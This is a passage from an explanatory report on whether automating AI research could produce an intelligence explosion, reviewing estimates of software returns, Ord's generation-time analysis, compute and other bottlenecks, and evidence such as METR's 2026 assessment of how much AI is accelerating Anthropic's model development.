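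Epoch AI had much less data for four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), linear programming, and SAT solvers (which look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true). For each, the only figure for output was an average rate of improvement over several years, and the input was the number of people publishing papers. So each estimate combines a deliberately vague starting assumption with a single data point. All four central estimates are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. The model also requires a measure of how efficiently a finished system runs, whereas the computer vision figure measures how efficiently a system trains and the reinforcement learning figure measures how few examples it needs.

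*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains the methods behind these figures and is largely a survey of how to make such estimates from poor data.

Research does seem to yield higher returns in software than in most fields. For the American economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the returns at about 0.32 in an often-cited 2020 study, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At 0.25, research effort has to double four times for productivity to double once. That is much further from the threshold than 0.83 is.

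Even so, Epoch AI does not think its numbers are strong evidence that software alone could cause an explosion. Software and hardware have improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try ideas they could not try before. If so, some of the progress attributed to research effort in the estimates came from better hardware.

If the chess figure were exactly right, then with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, which give software returns of 0.83, each doubling would take 7 percent longer than the last. That is technically a fizzle, but a very gentle one, since efficiency would rise a thousandfold before doublings took twice as long as they did at the start.

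Automation could also begin with a jump. Suppose AI systems suddenly supply a hundred times as much research labour as the human staff did. With λ = 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling once a year, the next ten doublings would take somewhat over a year, even with software returns below 1 and growth slowing throughout. The numbers are invented and the jump ignores the chips needed for experiments, so this isn't a forecast. But over the first year or two, the size of the initial jump can matter more than whether returns are above or below 1. The equations therefore don't support the common view that returns of 1 separate a world that changes overnight from one that carries on as before.

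### From estimates to speed-ups

A forecast based on software returns also requires other numbers, including how far software can improve before it hits a limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, combines such numbers in a Monte Carlo model. A computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

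The result is only as reliable as the ranges used to produce it. To estimate how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, the modellers interviewed various people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of each, and had others review the answers. In the online discussion of the work, its author called these limits "especially speculative". He also accepted that a fair range for them would be much wider than the model's, and that using it would make really dramatic explosions more probable.

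Given this concession, any percentages from such a model show what follows from a set of guesses. Wider ranges for those guesses would raise the probability of dramatic outcomes, but they would also reflect greater ignorance, and a reader who sees only the final probability can't tell how much of it comes from that ignorance.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise finds the evidence for increasing returns, taken as a whole, suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. It recommends targeted experiments. One commenter doubts that experiments are the right approach and would rather study the real tasks that AI would have to take over and the obstacles to automating them, such as how many examples a system needs to learn a task and whether it can keep learning on the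 job. The two proposals are compatible, since experiments could help estimate λ and β more precisely, while a study of tasks would show how close AI is to the full automation that the equations assume.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

The analysis so far has treated improvement as continuous, with even the smallest gain in A immediately speeding up the next. In practice, development happens in steps, because somebody has to design a change, train a model with it and check the result before the new model can help. Ord's main contribution is to account for these steps.

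He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Neutrons released late slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor, and the delays in the AI loop could last months or years.

In steps, the growth equation becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is ability after n trips round the loop and f is the gain from one trip, which can depend on ability as strongly as we like. Try the gain that caused such trouble earlier, f(A) = A², starting from 2 and with one trip a year. After one year A is 6. Then it is 42, then 1,806, and after four years it is about 3.3 million.

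That growth is very fast, but it doesn't reach infinity by any date. In the smooth version, A went to infinity after six months, before the stepwise version had finished a single trip round the loop. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips can be finished by any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at that date, no matter how fast the gains grow.

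So growth can be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote. The basic equation doesn't allow this, because with a fixed exponent any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that other smooth equations do allow it, such as dA/dt = A log(A), which might describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows. These equations occupy a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote, but once the model includes steps, growth normally falls in that range.

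An asymptote is still possible if the trips around the loop get shorter and shorter. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, however many generations there are, and the total gains grow without limit.

Generation times can shrink toward zero and still fail the condition on time. If the trips take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without bound, so there is no date by which infinitely many trips are over. Ord gives an example with this schedule in which every trip multiplies A by 2^A, and even that extreme rate of improvement produces no asymptote.

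The condition on gains is easy to meet by comparison. If each trip takes half as long as the one before, adding a single point to A each time is enough for an asymptote. An asymptote therefore depends almost entirely on cutting the time per trip rather than on how much each trip achieves. I. J. Good's picture of machines designing ever better machines is about the size of the gains, so on Ord's analysis it leaves out the falling time per trip, which would matter most for an asymptote.

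People who watch for an explosion usually look at doubling times, which can mislead. Suppose ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third, and so on. Doubling times fall quickly, and someone using the basic equation would conclude that an asymptote lay ahead, but this pattern has none. Even so, ability would grow about 310-fold in twelve months. Ord also points out that progress can be very fast without an asymptote. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the shape of the curve never changed, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress.

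### Solomonoff's series

The clearest example of a shrinking generation time comes from Solomonoff, in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years, and he imagined that AI took over the work of keeping this going. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they think twice as fast, and they finish the next doubling in one year. After that they need half a year, then a quarter, and so on:

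2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4

After four years, there have been infinitely many doublings. Both of Ord's conditions hold, so this asymptote remains when growth happens in steps instead of smoothly.

Ord calls this a toy model. In practice, keeping up the pace of chip improvement has taken more and more researchers and money. Factories need time to make a new generation of chips, and that time does not halve just because designers think twice as fast.

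Growth stays finite if no trip round the loop can take less than three months. The first four trips still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so after 3.75 years computers are 16 times as fast. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold gain each year. At the four-year mark, where the original series went to infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast.

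The floor removes the asymptote and leaves exponential growth, with eight times as many doublings per year as at the beginning. Whether this would count as a fast takeoff depends on how big a gain separates human-level AI from superintelligence. At the final pace, takeoff would last a year if a 16-fold gain were enough and two and a half years if it took a thousandfold gain. Nobody knows how big the gain would have to be, or even whether speed is the right measure.

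The loop seems almost certain to have a minimum length. Ord mentions loops that take decades to produce a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months to find a better way of training models, and seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. A model that keeps rewriting this software will probably run out of useful changes to make, because the model itself stays the same. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, considers AI systems that keep shortening the training of their successors. Ord discusses this idea and expects training time to reach a minimum too.

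He finds it quite plausible that growth would pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generation times shorten towards machine timescales and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, ability levels off near some ceiling. During the second phase, a curve with a vertical asymptote could fit the growth for a while.

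This limits what even a good estimate of software returns can tell us. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, and measurements cover only part of it. Returns could later cross 1 in either direction. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence, but he would also track how returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which seems sensible because a company knows how long its training runs take, whereas λ and β have to be estimated from noisy data.

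### What the equations leave out

The model's biggest omission is intelligence. In the equations that use L = CA, A measures how much research labour a chip can supply, so an explosion in A means an enormous number of AI researchers at a fixed level of skill. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He thinks the model may serve as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter, and would do so whenever that gave better results. But nobody who uses the model has shown how the growth in intelligence that Good wrote about would proceed.

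A huge supply of labour may not turn into superintelligence. Ord points out that much recent progress has relied on tasks with checkable answers, and that even unlimited compute might not make today's kinds of system good at other tasks. An efficiency explosion could then finish with AI still below human level in some fields. The model has been called a lower bound, which may be true of how much research gets done but is hardly true of how intelligent the resulting systems are.

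Measuring intelligence directly is difficult because the shape of a curve depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. An asymptote depends less on the scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. But even an asymptote can be harmless on some scales. If the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity, the system has merely stopped making mistakes at that kind of task.

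The equations also have no ceiling. In a model with a constant β, ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, so progress can slow but never stops. Real software might reach a limit. Ord lists several possible limits, such as the best that a silicon chip can do, the best that a neural network can do with a given amount of compute, and a lack of training data in fields where people have written little down. The ceiling could be far above human level or fairly close to it, and different starting points might lead to different ceilings.

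Some simplifications make growth look too slow. The software model holds compute fixed, but companies are buying more of it, and more compute would increase the number of AI researchers. Epoch AI notes that an explosion from software and hardware together requires much weaker conditions than one from software alone.

Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. L = CA assumes that AI already does all of the research, so it skips the period when people and machines share the work and people may be the slowest part of it. The equations also treat research as pure thought, so they leave out the delays that would arise if a hundred times as many AI researchers ran many more experiments on the same chips.

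## What could slow the loop down?

Besides thought, AI research needs chips, data, time and, for now, people. Any of these could run short. Most critics of the intelligence explosion accept that AI would keep improving, but they think the loop would speed up less than the growth equations allow, or would speed up rapidly for a while and then slow down.

### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies kept this up for decades, but only by adding more and more researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The progress each researcher made fell by half about every ten years.

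AI research has already used up some of its easy gains, which came from discoveries that can be made only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

AI agents doing research also seem to run out of easy ideas. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, set AI agents to work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. This is only weak evidence, because the agents' results come from a single run.

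Diminishing returns to research could slow the loop down. The usual reply is that a software loop would supply its own extra researchers, and Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this could overcome the diminishing returns.

That depends on whether software returns are above 1, and recent estimates are very close to 1. Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency (about 2.5 times a year) with growth in research staff (about 2.4 times a year) and gets 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues also count the compute that companies use for experiments, and assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives exactly 1. So ideas get harder to find, but we can't tell from these numbers whether AI researchers would multiply fast enough to make up for it.

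### Experiments need chips

If AI supplied a hundred times as many researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would get a hundredth of the computing time for experiments. The gain in research speed would depend on how well more thinking could substitute for more experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. Below 1, even an unlimited amount of labour raises output only up to a ceiling. There is no ceiling at 1 or above.

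The table shows how much research output would rise if labour and compute started out equally important and only labour increased. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, output is the harmonic average of the two inputs, so a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or 1.98.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
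| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | no ceiling |

Economists can estimate the elasticity from what companies buy. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher. A company with an elasticity of 2.58 would buy about six times as many per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0 would not change the mix.

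In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this method in two ways to data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite answers.

The baseline version counts compute as a number of calculations. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity is 2.58. If that's right, thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. This version assumes that a given amount of compute is as useful for research when the leading models are enormous as when they are small.

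The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. These models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. The estimate is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of large experiments would make no more progress than the present staff. This version assumes that researchers have not become better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones.

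The data are too thin to support either conclusion, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they admit, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

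The first estimate isn't very stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That put it on the other side of the dividing line, although they call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar.

Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion much harder. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Doubling AI labour would then raise total research effort by only about 26 percent, and software returns would shrink to a third of the usual estimates. Their central estimate for language models, which Tadepalli lists as 1.89, would fall to 0.63.

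### Ways around a shortage of chips

Good researchers waste fewer experiments. As Whitfill and Wu point out, they can choose experiments more carefully and use small ones to plan large ones. Adding a hundred researchers of ordinary ability might not save much compute this way, but adding a few far better ones could.

A compute shortage would eventually stop software progress from accelerating, but progress could become much faster before then. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that speed, a year's worth of progress would take about twelve days.

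Better software also reduces the compute some experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many of these models, so the number of experiments can grow along with AI labour. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they need to test ideas at the size of the largest current models. Those training runs can still take up a whole data centre, even with a better algorithm.

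### Could an experiment settle the compute question?

In 2025 Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly assigned amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made almost as much progress as the others, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. They also wanted to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could do that properly, because it takes as much compute as training a leading model.

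The randomised experiment was still only a proposal in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but they admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of human researchers. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

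Some of the tools for the version with agents now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an experimenter can change only an AI researcher's budget. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments with only 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. Experiments like these could show how much small-scale AI research depends on compute, but the dispute is mostly about research at the largest scale.

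### Some gains grow with compute

Chips could also limit progress by capping the size of training runs. Some algorithms save a lot of compute in a big training run but little in a small one, so their benefits would stop growing if training runs stopped growing.

The usual estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), is that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The paper found that changes in how the benefits of algorithms vary with scale contributed very little to this gain.

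In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed modern improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements had less than doubled its efficiency. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, had made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

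Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold when the networks had to reach an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute that developers used in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a further 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can explain.

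If they are right, companies that stopped adding compute would lose much of what people call algorithmic progress. Finding new algorithms could also become harder, because a method that helps only at a large scale looks unimpressive in a small test. Josephson (2025) concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and check.

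The experiments have serious limits. The largest networks had about 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and a small error in the trend would make a big difference when extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023. The study also leaves out everything developers have discovered since then, including recent advances in reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but they explain this differently. Companies were adding compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would exploit it. AI systems with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for ones that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a good reply, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

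Davidson accepts the objection in part, because researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale of hardware, and they could not keep doing so if the hardware stayed the same. A measure that adjusts for this shows efficiency in image recognition doubling every 16 months instead of every nine, which is one reason he lowers his estimate of software returns.

Dependence on scale could also help companies that already have a lot of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the gain from better algorithms at a fixed compute budget might be much larger when that budget is large. A new algorithm could therefore help a big company today more than past averages suggest, even if the company bought no more chips.

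Data may also be a limit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Filtering training text probably gives a one-time gain. But AI systems might be able to keep producing new practice tasks, so data for later stages of training could be easier to increase.

### The slowest step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them writing code and analysing results, and 10 deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days. That is a tenfold speed-up, and making the AI better at coding or analysis can't increase it.

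If a fraction p of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole project goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. For a 100-day project in which AI takes over 90 days of work, that would be a 10-fold speed-up. If the AI still needs nine days for its share, the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is only about 5.3-fold.

The same arithmetic applies to software. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. Some processes also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. They think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and that progress will come in "growth spurts" that stall when the parts that improved less start to dominate.

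AI could take over the remaining work too. If it did 99 percent of the work instead of 90, the limit on the speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Researchers can also rearrange the work. If coding takes almost no time, for example, they can try ten ideas instead of spending days choosing the best one.

Tadepalli includes both of these possibilities in a model of AI research. If no task can substitute for another, automating 90 percent of the work can raise output at most tenfold, as in the example. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 370 times the original output, although research would approach it only with an enormous supply of AI labour.

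In this model, an explosion requires that automation spread fast enough and that AI labour become cheap fast enough. To estimate how fast automation spreads, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. At that rate, automation spreads more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The efficiency of AI labour is more likely to be the bottleneck, because its returns are only just above 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion.

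The estimate for automation assumes that an AI able to do tasks of a given length can do every shorter one. But choosing which experiment to run might take an expert only an hour, and AI could remain bad at it long after learning to write programs that take people weeks. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of chips could prevent some of the explosions it counts.

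### Some work takes time

Adding researchers can't speed up every step. Ho and Whitfill imagine infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Even they could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. These delays set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time.

Adding chips is slower still, and local opposition can delay it further. According to Cunningham and colleagues, opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even so, the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

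Work in the outside world could be slower still. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert expects AI to become far better than people at writing code and finding bugs, while software as a whole still faces largely the same constraints. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other economically valuable work. The loop could then run very fast without producing a superintelligence.

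Delays like these limit the loop's speed but don't stop it. Many people who expect an explosion already allow for some of them. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Three years of progress in one year would be extraordinary, but much slower than a takeoff that lasts a weekend.

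### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the fullest philosophical case against a fast takeoff. It disputes the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Like others, Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks hold back progress. He also gives three reasons that don't depend on these arguments.

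Thorstad argues that growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude is very rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence, and he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers, who gives little support for the proportionality thesis. It is less damaging to later arguments based on software returns, which at least start from measurements. AI efficiency has already grown by several orders of magnitude (3,360-fold even on the lower estimate), but it would be new for that growth to keep accelerating.

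Thorstad also points to physical limits. Engineers can make transistors only so small, and computers need energy. This overlaps a little with the difficulty of making chips, but more time would not remove a physical limit. Like other possible ceilings, though, these limits could be far above human level.

His remaining reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. If each doubling of efficiency adds one fixed step of useful ability, a thousandfold increase adds only about ten steps. How large a gain that seems depends on the scale used to measure ability, as with Elo ratings. But the objection would hold even if software returns were well above 1, because an explosion in efficiency might still produce only modest gains in what AI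 can do.

### Which obstacles have the most evidence?

Of the things that could slow the loop down, diminishing returns have the most evidence behind them. Researchers have measured them over decades and in many industries, and estimates for software differ only on whether AI labour could more than offset them. Delays from training runs and factories have the next most evidence. Nobody disputes that these delays exist, but it's unclear how much AI could shorten them.

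Experiments directly support scale dependence, but they are small and cover nothing after 2023. The slowest step certainly limits how fast the loop can run, but there is very little evidence about which research tasks AI will keep failing at, or for how long.

The compute bottleneck has the weakest evidence of the five, because the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. It may also be the most important. If large experiments are irreplaceable, extra AI researchers would not speed up progress until they had more chips.

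## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI, so researchers can now measure things that earlier writers had to guess at. The easiest cases to understand are systems that improve one small part of the process, because it is clear what the systems could change and what people kept fixed.

### Systems that improve parts of AI

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for more changes. The Gemini models and the scoring method stay fixed. Google tried the system on its own operations, where it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's computing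 capacity. It also made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster.

Speeding up that calculation cut Gemini's training time by only about 1 percent. Even if the calculation had taken no time, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helped to train one, so there is a feedback loop, but a saving of 1 percent does little to speed up the next round. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months.

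The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to the old idea of a program that rewrites itself. It is a coding agent, a language model plus ordinary software that lets the model open files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites this software, including its own editing tools. A fixed procedure tests each new version on programming problems and chooses which versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The changes to its software included more precise file editing and a step that tries several solutions before picking one.

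That is a big improvement, but it brought the agent only to about the level of the best openly available hand-designed agents. The language model inside it never changed. Ord expects any system that rewrites only the software around a fixed model to run out of useful changes, and this one probably would have too.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits a training program that is tiny by current standards, uses it to train a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better than before. The data, the test and the time limit stay fixed. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. These also worked on a larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

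The Darwin Gödel Machine got better tools, and AlphaEvolve made a later Gemini model slightly cheaper to train. In both cases the feedback loop was real but weak, and the language model that proposed the improvements was no better at proposing them afterwards.

### Research without a score

All three systems also had a numerical goal. Agents have done worse at deciding what to measure and working out what a result means, which make up much of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

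Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please when somebody else answers it. But the failures are informative because the agents did not get stuck on the programming, as they would have a few years ago.

Ordinary programming has a milder version of the same problem. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, roughly half of AI agents' SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests would be rejected by the software's maintainers. Scores on checkable tasks therefore tend to exaggerate how useful agents are.

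### What Anthropic reports about itself

Small demonstrations are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up a whole company. People often confuse two measures of the speedup, labour uplift and overall acceleration. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now produce with it. Overall acceleration is the current rate of improvement in AI ability divided by an earlier reference rate. Labour uplift is usually much larger, because research also needs chips and time.

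Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

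That is a very rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If those tasks had taken up 26 percent of everyone's working time, and AI now did them instantly, the company would get through its work about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the other tasks could easily matter more. Anthropic also acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

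Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies a labour uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Research output need not rise eightfold too, because coding is only part of the job. If coding has a weight of one-third in research output, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code doubles output. Kwa finds an uplift above two in all the standard economic models he tries.

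Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. But AI systems can use more lines than necessary, and when code is nearly free, a company will probably write a lot that it would once have skipped. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are hard to trust. In a survey of AI use in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically said they worked three times as fast with AI, but that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People do extra tasks because AI has made them easy, and these tasks are often less valuable.

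Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and its framing may have influenced the answers. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before taking it over completely. Six months later, METR reported that something like this acceleration had happened.

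### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked on the later assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. It is the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up a leading laboratory, mainly because METR saw data that outsiders normally cannot. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in algorithms and in the use of chips, the compute used for training, staff numbers, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

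METR depends on AI companies for access but not for money. It is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although companies give it free use of their models. Its staff do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. They thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising because diminishing returns should hold progress back.

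The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the index before and after October 2025. Thomas illustrates the method in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* with an invented example in which a rise of 15 points a year becomes 30, doubling the rate. The actual rate after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

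Some of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. These models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at released models can make that argument.

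The result does not depend entirely on them, though. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. Its documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the METR report, put it at 1.5 or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the addition of the new models.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than its estimate of 1.9. Most project staff thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Thomas says the choice of method changes the estimate even more than its confidence interval implies. For all AI developers together, METR's figure was lower, about 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or the rest of the industry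 may also have better models in-house than outsiders can test.

### Reasons to doubt the figure

The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If AI has improved less at messier work, such as choosing a research direction, a doubling on the index overstates the improvement in overall ability. METR acknowledges this and limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". This limitation seems to matter, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at the part of research that is easy to check.

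The comparison period could also be misleading. METR saw reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. As with Elo ratings, nobody can establish that a point near the top of the index represents as much ability as a point lower down, so doubling the points gained per year may not double the rate of progress.

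The estimate could also be too low. A German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and a twelve-month average would partly hide such a rise. AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

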